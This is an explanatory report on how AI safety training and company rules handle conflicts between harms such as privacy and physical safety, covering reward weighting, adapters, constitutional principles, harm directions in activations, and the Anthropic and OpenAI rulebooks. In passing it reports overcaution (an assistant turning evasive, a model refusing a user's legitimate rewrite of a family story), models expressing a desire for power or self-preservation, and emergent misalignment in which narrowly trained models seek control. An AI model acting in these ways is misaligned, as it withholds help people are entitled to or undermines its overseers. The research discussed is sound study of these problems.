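Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, and the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER did not prevent a more sudden collapse in a summarization task. The covariance rule also doesn't explain the main result very well, because accuracy fell on the math problems even though negative covariances were rare. Lu and Jiang point out that the rule covers only one step at a time.

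One of the paper's six datasets was about safety, but we can learn little about harms from it. A classifier that detects toxic language scored harmlessness, so politely worded instructions for making a bomb would probably have passed. The model also scored 0.999 out of 1 before training began, which left almost no room for improvement.

### Prompts that limit both rewards

Another explanation is that the prompts cause the problem. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each prompt 16, 32 or 64 times and rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. On prompts about safety, more than 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more answers didn't raise the best scores available. Larger samples didn't improve training on both goals at once either. At every sample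 size, about 99.5% of the trained model's replies were harmless, and a judge preferred its replies for helpfulness 53% to 54% of the time.

The researchers' solution is to have a language model merge a safety prompt with an ordinary request, so that a good reply has to handle both. The model in training then answers several versions of the merged prompt, and the researchers keep the version whose best safe answer and worst unsafe answer differ most in helpfulness. With about 5,900 of these new examples, 96.5% of replies were harmless and the helpfulness rate was 79.1%. The two strongest alternatives produced harmless replies 94% to 95% of the time, with helpfulness rates of 69% to 70%.

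Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on one set of prompts and helpfulness on another, so these figures don't show how often a single reply was both harmless and helpful. The idea could still help with conflicts between harms. A model can learn about privacy from a request for a stranger's phone number and about danger from a question about explosives, but neither prompt shows it what to do when protecting privacy puts someone in danger. To learn that, it would need training prompts like the one about the suicidal friend.

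### Harmlessness as a single objective

The table shows what the harm side of each reward contained.

| Work | Objectives in safety training | Content of the harm objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glaese and colleagues | Preference and rule-following | Average of all the rule scores |
| Mu and colleagues | Helpfulness and safe behavior | Weighted sum of statements, mostly about refusing |
| Lu and Jiang | Harmlessness, length as a stand-in for helpfulness, and brevity | One toxicity score |
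| Chen and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness | One preference label |
| Huang and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness, with truthfulness in some tests | One verdict of safe or unsafe |

In all three studies from 2026, the researchers developed methods for handling many objectives but treated harmlessness as a single objective. Safe RLHF did the same in 2023. Its framework allowed several costs, but it used only one cost model. Because each study gave harm a single score, none can show whether privacy and physical safety conflict during training.

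The obstacle to training on each harm separately is probably the data rather than the mathematics. Chen and colleagues proved that their procedure converges for any number of objectives, and the covariance rule also holds for any number. But BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF come with ready-made preference labels only for helpfulness and overall harmlessness, not for privacy or fairness separately. Researchers could build preference pairs for each harm from the category labels on each reply, though they would first have to decide how to treat replies that do more than one kind of harm.

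### One correction for each reply

IBM researchers have come closer to keeping the harms apart by correcting replies after the model has written them. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trained six adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior when switched on. Five adapters each handle one type of harm (profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behavior or violence), and the sixth handles harm in general. A router, also an adapter, classifies each reply by type of harm, and the matching adapter rewrites it. If the router finds no harm, the original reply can go out unchanged.

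This design leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so teaching one adapter about violence can't make another worse at handling bias. Earlier work on privacy and fairness had to find and suppress the neurons or weights that the two shared. To cover another harm, a developer can train one new adapter and briefly retrain the router. The adapters also reuse the original model's computations, so the delay before a correction begins doesn't grow as a conversation gets longer.

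The routing was a clearer success than the specialized training. The router's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was above 80% on three safety datasets. Even the version built on a 2-billion-parameter model generally matched or beat an untrained model six times its size. But the F1 score is an average that gives common harms more weight, so it could hide poor results on rare ones. When AI judges compared each corrected reply with the harmful original, the trained adapters did only about as well as IBM's untrained Granite models, which had only instructions to fix the reply.

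The system can't handle a reply that does two kinds of harm. The router picks only the most likely type, so a reply that both insults a group and encourages violence goes to one adapter, which is meant to fix only one of those problems. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining several adapters in future work. The judges also rated each correction by the criterion for the harm its adapter was meant to fix. A rewrite that removed the violence but added a stereotype could therefore win, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that happened.

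None of the six adapters is for privacy. The router might send reply A, which contains the friend's address, to the adapter for unethical behavior or the one for general harm. Nothing in reply B would lead the router to send it to any adapter.

### The costs of separate rewards

Separate rewards need more labels, though perhaps fewer than one would expect. Sparrow's raters judged at most five rules per conversation, to avoid fatigue, so checking one conversation against all 23 would take five sessions. The researchers normally avoided this by labeling only the rule that a participant was trying to make Sparrow break, and the rule model learned more from each conversation than the general classifier did. AI graders reduce the work further, but they have to be accurate. In tests by Mu and colleagues, the smallest grader judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%.

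The number of weight combinations is a bigger problem. With two rewards and weights that change in steps of a tenth, there are 11 combinations to try. With five rewards, one each for privacy, fairness, physical safety, autonomy and offense, there are 1,001. No developer would train that many models, so most of the front would go unexplored.

Rare harms have too little data. Separating them exposes the shortage, as with Sparrow's five weak rules, but does not fix it. Targeted probing helps, because raters who try to make the model break one particular rule get it to break that rule more often than raters who look for any harm. Campbell and colleagues instead gave each example of a rare harm more weight when they trained the router. If one type of harm was ten times as common as the rarest, each of its examples counted a tenth as much. This stops common harms from dominating, but it also treats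 all types as equally important, whatever their severity.

That raises the question of who should decide. Glaese and colleagues wrote that conflicts and weights between rules "can be changed after the fact", since the labels for each rule remain available. This may be the best argument for keeping the labels separate, because a developer can correct the balance without starting again. They also warned that the same method could enforce harmful rules, and wanted people affected by the rules to know about them and share control. In their own study, though, experts helped the researchers write the rules, and every rule had the same weight. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant stakeholders had already agreed on a policy, and treated its design as outside the scope of their work.

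Automatic weighting can change the balance between objectives without anyone deciding to change it. In one of Lu and Jiang's runs, accuracy began with a third of the total weight and ended with 74%, because its covariance stayed below a target the researchers had set. This seems harmless enough for math problems. If the objectives were privacy and physical safety, a developer might start by weighting them equally and end up with a model trained mostly on one. The developer would have to check the training logs to find out.

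## What speaks for treating harm as one thing?

A general notion of harm can, in principle, cover cases that nobody listed, and every list of harms leaves something out. Sparrow's 23 rules missed some harms that raters found when they probed for harm in general, and most harm taxonomies have no entry for the danger of turning away a user whose friend is suicidal. A general notion also saves developers from labeling each harm separately and finding enough examples of the rare ones. Philosophy offers unified definitions too. Feinberg, for example, defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, which covers a leaked address as well as a broken leg.

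If models can use a single notion of harm, a model that has learned about a few harms, or only about harm in the abstract, should also avoid harms its training didn't cover. Several experiments suggest that this happens to a considerable extent.

### Nine principles about the good of humanity

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how little a model needs to be told. They used Anthropic's method, in which a model labels training data according to written principles, but replaced the usual principles with nine about the good of humanity, none of which mentions privacy, slurs or weapons. Under one principle, the model picks the reply that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Under another, it picks the reply that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

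A language model wrote 97,706 questions designed to bring out worrying traits in an AI system, such as a stated desire for power or for its own survival. A small model answered each question twice, and a model with 175 billion parameters chose the better answer according to a principle drawn at random. Kundu and colleagues trained a reward model of the same size on these choices. Neither the principles nor the questions targeted ordinary harms such as toxic language or criminal advice.

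They then tested the reward model on 500 pairs of replies where four crowdworkers had agreed which reply was less harmful. It picked that reply more often than a reward model of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for a general notion of harm, although such human labels are noisy, so the model trained on them was not a very strong baseline.

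A second comparison shows more clearly that the principles themselves mattered. Two reward models learned from the same questions and replies, but one used labels based on specific principles about five traits, and the other used labels based on the nine general principles. The model with the general principles did better on the 500 pairs, and only the principles could explain the difference.

Kundu and colleagues also trained one assistant on the general principles and another on Anthropic's earlier, more specific principles, using the same human labels for helpfulness in both cases. Crowdworkers who chatted with both found the first about as helpful as the second and nearly as harmless. The first was also much less likely to express a desire for power or self-preservation. But the earlier principles bundled harms together too, so the experiment compares a very general notion of harm with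 a fairly general one. It doesn't show how either would compare with training on each harm separately.

### Where the general principles fell short

In nine tests of specific traits such as risk-seeking, the reward model with principles targeted at those traits did somewhat better on average than the general ones. The gap was largest for an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the general reward models preferred the safer answer only about 60% of the time (chance would be 50%). Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. The same could be true of many small harms. Revealing one person's medical appointment makes little difference to humanity, so a principle about the good of humanity might miss it, though nobody tested this.

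The general principles worked well for the subtle traits only with a 175-billion-parameter reward model, although smaller reward models could identify ordinary harmful replies fairly well.

Another problem appeared when Kundu and colleagues left out the helpfulness labels. The assistant was at its best after about 250 training steps and then became evasive, telling users to consult human experts instead of answering. Crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive replies when both replies were harmless, and in their comparisons the assistant's harmlessness eventually fell. But the same assistant was the most harmless of the three they trained when measured by an automatic score that didn't penalize evasiveness. So even with a single notion of harm, someone had to decide whether evasiveness counts against a reply.

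The principles also don't define what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem", because the AI system has to interpret the phrase itself. They expect its interpretation to vary with language, culture and era, and to depend in some complex way on the text the model first learned from. They also don't know whether the approach reduces discrimination or perpetuates it. As one follow-up, they propose rewriting the principles to emphasize equal treatment, which would mean naming fairness separately again.

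The model that applied the nine principles had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about cruelty, theft and prejudice, so a short instruction could draw on what it had learned. The main result therefore shows that a large model can connect many particular harms to one general idea, but not that the idea is simple or that everyone would agree on what it includes.

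There is some evidence that long lists of principles contain a lot of repetition. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 185 principles and had a language model use each one to choose between replies in 1,800 conversations. The researchers then used a statistical method to find overlapping principles, and cut one constitution from 58 principles to 15 while keeping strong results on safety tests. But the principles fell into six groups rather than one. The collection included principles about helpfulness and general human values, so the six groups are not six kinds of harm.

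### Training on one harm and testing on another

A more direct test of generalization is to train a model on one kind of harm and see how it handles another. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started with a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful. It gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

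Three of the four constitutions came from the main traditions in moral philosophy: deontology, virtue ethics and consequentialism, which judges actions by their results and includes utilitarianism. The fourth described a subordinate assistant that leaves all ultimate goals to humans. For each constitution, a larger model criticized and rewrote answers to harmful requests, and Mistral then learned to imitate the rewritten answers.

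Every training set had 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 about safety. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in the broad version, only harassment in one narrow version, and only illegal acts in the other. To keep the test fair, two AI models screened 700 candidate examples about harassment for chemical or biological content, and the researchers removed the two that had any. The models also screened the examples about illegal acts for misinformation and found none.

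The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful in the two categories the narrow training left out. Before safety training, it was 97.6% for chemical and biological requests and 90.7% for misinformation.

| Constitution | Chemical and biological, after broad training | Chemical and biological, after harassment only | Misinformation, after broad training | Misinformation, after illegal acts only |
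| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtue ethics | 8.6 | 44.3 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Consequentialist | 13.8 | 31.9 | 5.2 | 24.4 |
| Deontological | 7.6 | 36.7 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Subordinate | 10.5 | 44.3 | 24.1 | 28.9 |

Training models not to help with harassment, using only 500 examples, more than halved their rate of harmful answers on an unrelated subject, chemical and biological dangers. But these models still gave harmful answers to between 32% and 44% of requests on that subject, compared with 8% to 14% for models trained broadly, so relying on generalization alone would leave a serious gap.

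HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model can improve its score by refusing more often. The 500 helpful examples make blanket refusal less likely, but they don't rule out a general increase in caution. The study also covers only one small model and two pairs of categories. Del Pinal and colleagues want to see many more combinations tested, partly because the ranking of the constitutions changed with the training data. Virtue ethics produced the safest model after broad training, while consequentialism produced the safest model after training on harassment.

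In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one explanation, that different kinds of bad training lead to a similar internal representation of general misalignment, which is more stable than a narrow one. That would fit the idea that models treat harm as one thing. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the cause is still contested and the effects vary. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave harmful recommendations.

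### Do models represent harm as one thing?

Researchers can also look inside a model. As a language model reads a prompt, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find how the model represents harm, researchers often compare averages:

direction = average activations for harmful prompts − average activations for harmless prompts

If privacy violations, violence and hate speech all corresponded to the same direction in the space of a model's possible activations, that would suggest that the model represents them as one thing.

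Judging that a request is harmful is different from refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request. At the first point, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, by whether the model would refuse it. In Llama 2, the harm direction and the refusal direction had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

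To test whether the harm direction affects the model's judgment, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. When they added the harm direction to the activations, the answer tended to change from "No" to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, it usually stayed at "No". The second result is harder to interpret than the first, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. A reader raised this in the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to work fairly superficially, by producing refusal words.

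They also found that harm directions vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but strengthening any of them raised the overall refusal rate in much the same way. A model may therefore distinguish between harms more finely than its refusals suggest.

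In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that a model represents harm internally as one thing. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, for each of 55 narrow kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. Each probe gave a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In all but one of the model's layers, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the 55 probe directions.

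The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones from a general-purpose dataset. The two groups differed in subject and style as well as in harm, and comparing every category with such a baseline could make the directions look alike. Accuracy fell from 0.90 on similar prompts to 0.65 on new datasets. The weapons probe gave high scores to the words "Halifax" and "the". After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction, newly trained probes still recognized the harmful prompts with high accuracy, so one direction had not captured everything that distinguished those prompts.

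*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report by Maruyama and Pace, shows how misleading such probes can be. They examined seven kinds of harm at 39 points during the training of Olmo 3 7B. Even near the start, before the model had learned much, the directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, so they must have relied largely on vocabulary. The seven directions had something in common throughout training but never became one, and privacy stayed furthest from the others. A later version of the report found that privacy prompts were easy to separate in the untrained model even after rewording, so privacy's distance may come from some surface feature of the prompts rather than from the model treating privacy as a different kind of harm.

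### A shared direction and eleven remainders

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, controlled for these surface features much better. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that had nearly the same wording. For example, both prompts in one pair ask for a plan for a hidden indoor operation, one to grow cannabis and the other to grow tomatoes. They made 100 pairs for each of 11 categories of harm, plus 100 that mixed the categories, and studied three models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

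The mixed pairs gave a direction for harm in general, and the other sets gave one direction for each category. Park and colleagues then removed the general part from each category's direction:

remainder = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ

Here v is the category's direction and ĝ is the general direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the general direction was (1, 0) and the privacy direction was (3, 2). The part that privacy shares with harm in general would be (3, 0), and the remainder (0, 2).

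If harm were entirely one thing, the remainders would contain only the topic, such as computers or money. To test this, Park and colleagues added each remainder to the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The model answered yes much more often with the remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The remainders for the other five categories, including fraud and malware, had little or no effect, so most of what marks these categories as harmful seems to lie in the shared direction.

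The categories ranked in nearly the same order in all three models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training. Hate and adult content had the largest separate signals. This fits Feinberg's distinction between harm and offense loosely at best, because the hate category also includes terrorism and gender-based violence.

Refusals were less consistent across models. Park and colleagues measured how often each remainder made a model refuse a harmless request, and the correlations between models were only 0.59 to 0.80. Within each model, the remainders that led to more harmful judgments also tended to lead to more refusals, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. But in Qwen, a large rise in harmful judgments did not always bring many refusals. Its remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests it judged harmful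 by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of the requests. Its remainder for illegal activity raised that share by just 5.1 points, but made it refuse 7.1%.

The separate signals also partly merge as the model processes a prompt. Adding a remainder usually made the activations in later layers more similar to the general harm direction, and more so than adding a random direction did. This suggests that specific signals can contribute to the general one.

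These results come from three models of similar size and one list of categories, and Park and colleagues counted refusals by searching for fixed phrases such as "I cannot". Still, their use of matched prompts makes this study the most convincing of those on representation. Models seem to represent harm in general, along with additional information about at least some particular harms.

### Recognizing a harm and ranking two

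A shared notion of harm helps a model recognize harms that nobody listed. It would explain why training on harassment made a model more careful about chemical weapons, and why nine principles about humanity helped a reward model recognize toxic replies. If training on some harms did not carry over to others, developers would have to list every harm they wanted the model to avoid.

Ranking two conflicting harms is a different task. In the example with two numbers, suppose the direction for physical danger is (3, −2). Its shared part is (3, 0), the same as for privacy. A score based only on the shared direction would be 3 for both, so it would indicate harm but not which kind. The remainders, (0, 2) for privacy and (0, −2) for physical danger, would distinguish the two, but they don't determine whether a loss of privacy is worse than a risk to someone's life.

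The experiments on activations also concern requests rather than replies. When a user asks for the address of a friend who has sent a goodbye message, a model might well represent the request as a privacy risk, but the danger to the friend comes from reply B, which declines to help. None of these studies measured whether a model represents the harm its own refusal could cause.

Treating harm as one thing has a real advantage because a general principle produces a ranking of replies. An AI judge asked which reply a person who loves humanity would prefer can consider the friend's life even if no category mentions it. It might well choose reply A, which helps find the address, or reply D, which urges the user to call the emergency services. A content checklist would favor reply B over reply A.

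But the ranking then depends on the judge's own moral views, which the usual tests don't reveal. Kundu and colleagues used 500 pairs on which four crowdworkers agreed. Choosing such pairs made the answers reliable but probably excluded most cases in which one harm competes with another.

The four constitutions of Del Pinal and colleagues show how much such tests can miss. When a user asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, the rewritten answer was a refusal under all four, though the reasons differed. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist and deontological models gave harmful answers to only 2.9% and 3.8% of harassment requests, so a safety test would rate them about equally. But their stated moral views were very different. On a separate set of statements, the consequentialist model took the utilitarian side 84% of the time and the deontological side 32% of the time,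 compared with 35% and 96% for the deontological model.

The two constitutions could easily favor different replies about the friend's address. Under the deontological one, causing harm is worse than allowing it, which counts against reply A because it would expose the address. Under the consequentialist one, only the outcome matters, so reply A is better if the danger to the friend outweighs the loss of privacy. Del Pinal and colleagues didn't test the models on conflicts like this, and a model's stated beliefs may not predict what it would do. But two models with nearly the same record on clear cases could give opposite answers here, and a developer couldn't predict that from their harmlessness scores alone.

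## How do AI companies' written rules settle clashes between harms?

A company can make a model's choices between conflicting harms more predictable by publishing the rules it wants the model to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents that do this. Anthropic relies mainly on the model's judgment, while OpenAI relies mainly on a ranking of rules. Both also include some absolute prohibitions.

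### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. The constitution contains few rules. Anthropic instead wants Claude to understand a situation well enough that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself", and to act well where such rules would fail.

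In the part on avoiding harm, Anthropic lists values for Claude to weigh, in no particular order. They include access to information, creative work, privacy, the rule of law, people's welfare and autonomy, fairness, the safety of vulnerable groups, political and religious freedom, and the benefits of innovation. Of the five harms discussed here, privacy, fairness and autonomy appear by name, physical safety falls under welfare, and offense is missing. The list also includes benefits that a refusal can withhold, such as access to information. Almost no harm taxonomy accounts for that loss.

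When these values conflict, Anthropic suggests considering factors such as how likely and severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and whether they consented. It settles few conflicts in advance, but it does say that when a user wants help with something legal that endangers only that user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. This is close to Mill's view, and the experienced climber who asks about a dangerous solo route would probably get an answer.

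Anthropic's rules forbid a few acts without any such weighing. Under these "hard constraints", Claude must never, for example, help create weapons capable of mass casualties or produce sexual material involving children. These constraints can't clash with one another, because Claude can satisfy all of them by refusing.

Anthropic also ranks "broad safety", which mostly means not undermining human oversight of AI, above Claude's other ethical values. It does so because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good values will fail, according to a passage the AI commentator Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

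None of this ranks privacy against danger to life, so Claude has to use judgment about the friend's address. But Anthropic wants Claude to point users to emergency services whenever a life is at risk, so reply D, which urges the user to call them, is the most likely answer. If nobody could reach the emergency services, the constitution would permit Claude to reveal or withhold the address, and a reader couldn't predict which it would choose.

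### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the current version of its rules on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. It has reorganized the rules around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care.

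Of the five harms, only autonomy is also one of these values, where it is called human agency. Minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which could cover a friend who never appears in the conversation. It also includes following social norms, which comes closest to covering offense.

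The method for settling clashes has changed less than the headings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025), which details the ranking, OpenAI assigned every rule a level of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones. Nobody can override a rule at the top level, called root, during a conversation. The table shows where OpenAI placed some of its rules about the five harms.

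| Harm | Rule, shortened | Level | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Don't give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online | Root | Nobody |
| Fairness | Don't write hateful content about protected groups | Root | Nobody |
| Physical safety | Try to prevent imminent real-world harm | Root | Nobody |
| Autonomy | Don't help manipulate the political views of specific people or groups | Root | Nobody |
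| Offense | Don't write erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts | System | OpenAI |
| Offense | Don't abuse or harass individuals gratuitously | User | Users and developers |

Offense ranks lowest, and a user can often waive the protection against it. In OpenAI's examples, the model makes fun of a short, balding professor at his own request, but refuses to give a student new taunts to use on a gay schoolmate. It will write a roommate ad that excludes parents, but not one that excludes white people. OpenAI therefore treats demeaning a protected group as a different kind of wrong from rudeness, much as Waldron does.

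Even a root rule can include some weighing. A user who uploads an alumni directory can have the model extract everyone's phone number, because the user already has the numbers and the model adds little risk. The model would not be allowed to find the same numbers itself at the user's request.

A ranking can't settle a clash between two rules at the same level, and four of the five harms have rules at the top (root) level. OpenAI's tiebreaker is that the model "should default to inaction" when two root rules conflict.

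Suppose again that nobody can reach the emergency services. Giving out the friend's address would break the rule on privacy, and withholding it might break the rule on preventing imminent harm. The tiebreaker favors inaction, which here means withholding the address, so it selects reply B without comparing the two harms. Such a rule makes sense because a stalker could send the same message and the model can't check, but it leads to the same reply however certain the danger is. The outcome isn't entirely fixed, because OpenAI also wrote that whether information counts as private depends partly on context. A model might conclude that sharing the address in an emergency doesn't break the privacy rule.

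The 2026 version probably makes that conclusion less likely. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now describes the purpose of root rules with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on not exposing private information. He thinks this is a change for the worse. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they are little help with difficult cases.

### Teen safety, freedom and privacy

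OpenAI has discussed one clash between values much more openly. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) began by acknowledging that some of the company's principles conflict. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the statement in September 2025, three weeks after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

Altman gave adults' privacy and freedom a great deal of weight. He wanted their conversations with AI to have the same legal protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer, and he wanted adults to be able to use ChatGPT as they like, within broad limits. For teenagers, he ranked safety "ahead of privacy and freedom". The table shows what this meant in practice.

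| Situation | Adults | Teenagers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for flirtatious talk | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Asks for help with a story that depicts a suicide | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Has suicidal thoughts | Human review possible if a life is threatened | OpenAI tries to contact the parents, or the authorities if it can't reach them and harm is imminent |

Under this ranking, the rule on fiction denies a legitimate use to a teenager who writes seriously about grief. OpenAI accepts this because a teenager in danger could present a real plan as a story. Adults could do the same, but Altman gives more weight to their freedom.

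OpenAI has to know who is a teenager to apply different rules to them. Altman proposed a system that estimates age from how people use ChatGPT and treats anyone whose age is in doubt as under 18. In some places, the company might also ask for identification. He called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers. If the system recognizes 95 of them but also mistakes a tenth of the adults for teenagers, it will apply the teen rules to 95 teenagers and 90 adults. Those adults lose some freedom unless they give up some privacy to prove their age. A less cautious system would misjudge fewer adults but miss more teenagers, and any system that makes mistakes involves this trade-off. Treating doubtful cases as under 18 therefore puts teenagers' safety ahead of both their own privacy and that of adults.

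Alerts to parents involve a more direct trade between privacy and safety. OpenAI discloses something a teenager may have told nobody else, and takes away the choice of whom to tell, because the disclosure might save the teenager's life. But a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot, and an alert could endanger one with a violent parent. In those cases, which Altman's statement doesn't discuss, protecting privacy would also protect physical safety.

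### What OpenAI put into practice

OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, and trained reviewers can alert them to signs of serious distress. Parents can't read the conversations, and the alert contains only what they need to keep the teenager safe. This protects some of the teenager's privacy while still warning parents.

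In December 2025, OpenAI announced new rules for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*. The rules put safety first even when it conflicts with a teenager's other interests, such as intellectual freedom. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, and adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can confirm their age with a selfie.

Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, called the parental controls a good starting point. Vaishnavi J (2025), who runs a consultancy that advises companies on youth safety, took a stricter view, at least in the headline *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, which presents teen safety as a condition for being in the business at all. Some adults complained that OpenAI was treating them like children.

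The legal disputes continued after these measures. In November 2025, families and users filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, alleging that it released GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that the model was too eager to please. According to the complaints, the chatbot drove some people to suicide and others into delusions. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of distress and guide people toward real-world support.

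These are allegations, not evidence of whether age prediction and alerts work. Judging that would require data on how often the system misjudges people's age, how many alerts are false alarms and what happens to teenagers after an alert. A family is probably more likely to sue over a death than an adult is to sue because OpenAI wrongly treated them as 15, so legal pressure will tend to push OpenAI to favor physical safety over privacy and autonomy.

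### Do models follow the rules when values clash?

The largest published test of this question is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values, plus two more versions in which the user clearly favored one of them. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

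Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each one. Claude 4 Opus then scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it), once for each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement between models as

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations of the scores

The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result if six models score 1 for a value and six score 4. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 varied scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. The pattern was less clear for values such as social equity and justice. How a clash is settled therefore depends a good deal on which model a person uses.

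Companies' rules differ, so disagreement between them is expected. To test the rules themselves, Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges check answers from five OpenAI models against the version of the Model Spec in force at the time. An answer failed if most judges found that it broke the rules or couldn't tell whether it did. Each row of the table shows the percentage of 1,000 scenarios with each result.

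| Scenarios | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 76.1 | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3 | 60.7 | 3.6 |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9 | 82.1 | 5.1 |

The last column matters most for clashes, because if five models give quite different answers and all of them fail, perhaps no answer could have followed every rule. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found real contradictions. For example, one rule required models to assume that users have good intentions, while others required them to avoid helping with harm. A model would therefore break a rule whether it answered or refused a request that could serve either legitimate research or something dangerous.

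Still, such dead ends look fairly rare. Even where OpenAI's models disagreed most often, at least one of the five answers passed in about 95% of scenarios. Some of the remaining scenarios may just be hard questions that all five models got wrong. But the result depends heavily on the judges. In the scenarios with the very highest disagreement, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

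The judges often disagreed. Two judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, depending on the pair. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of answers, while OpenAI's o3 objected to 36%. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules rather than to mistakes.

One of these disagreements involved offense and autonomy. A user wanted to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis so that friends would relate to it, and the model refused out of respect for the story. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal followed the rules, because a model may push back when a request goes against the user's own interests, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it broke them, because users may have their own material transformed. The rules contained a passage supporting each reading. A developer who used one of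 these judges to train a model would be training it on that judge's reading of the rules.

The rules were also too coarse to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defense, every OpenAI model properly refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe and some didn't, but all the answers passed the compliance check. Reply B and reply D in the example of the friend's address differ in the same way.

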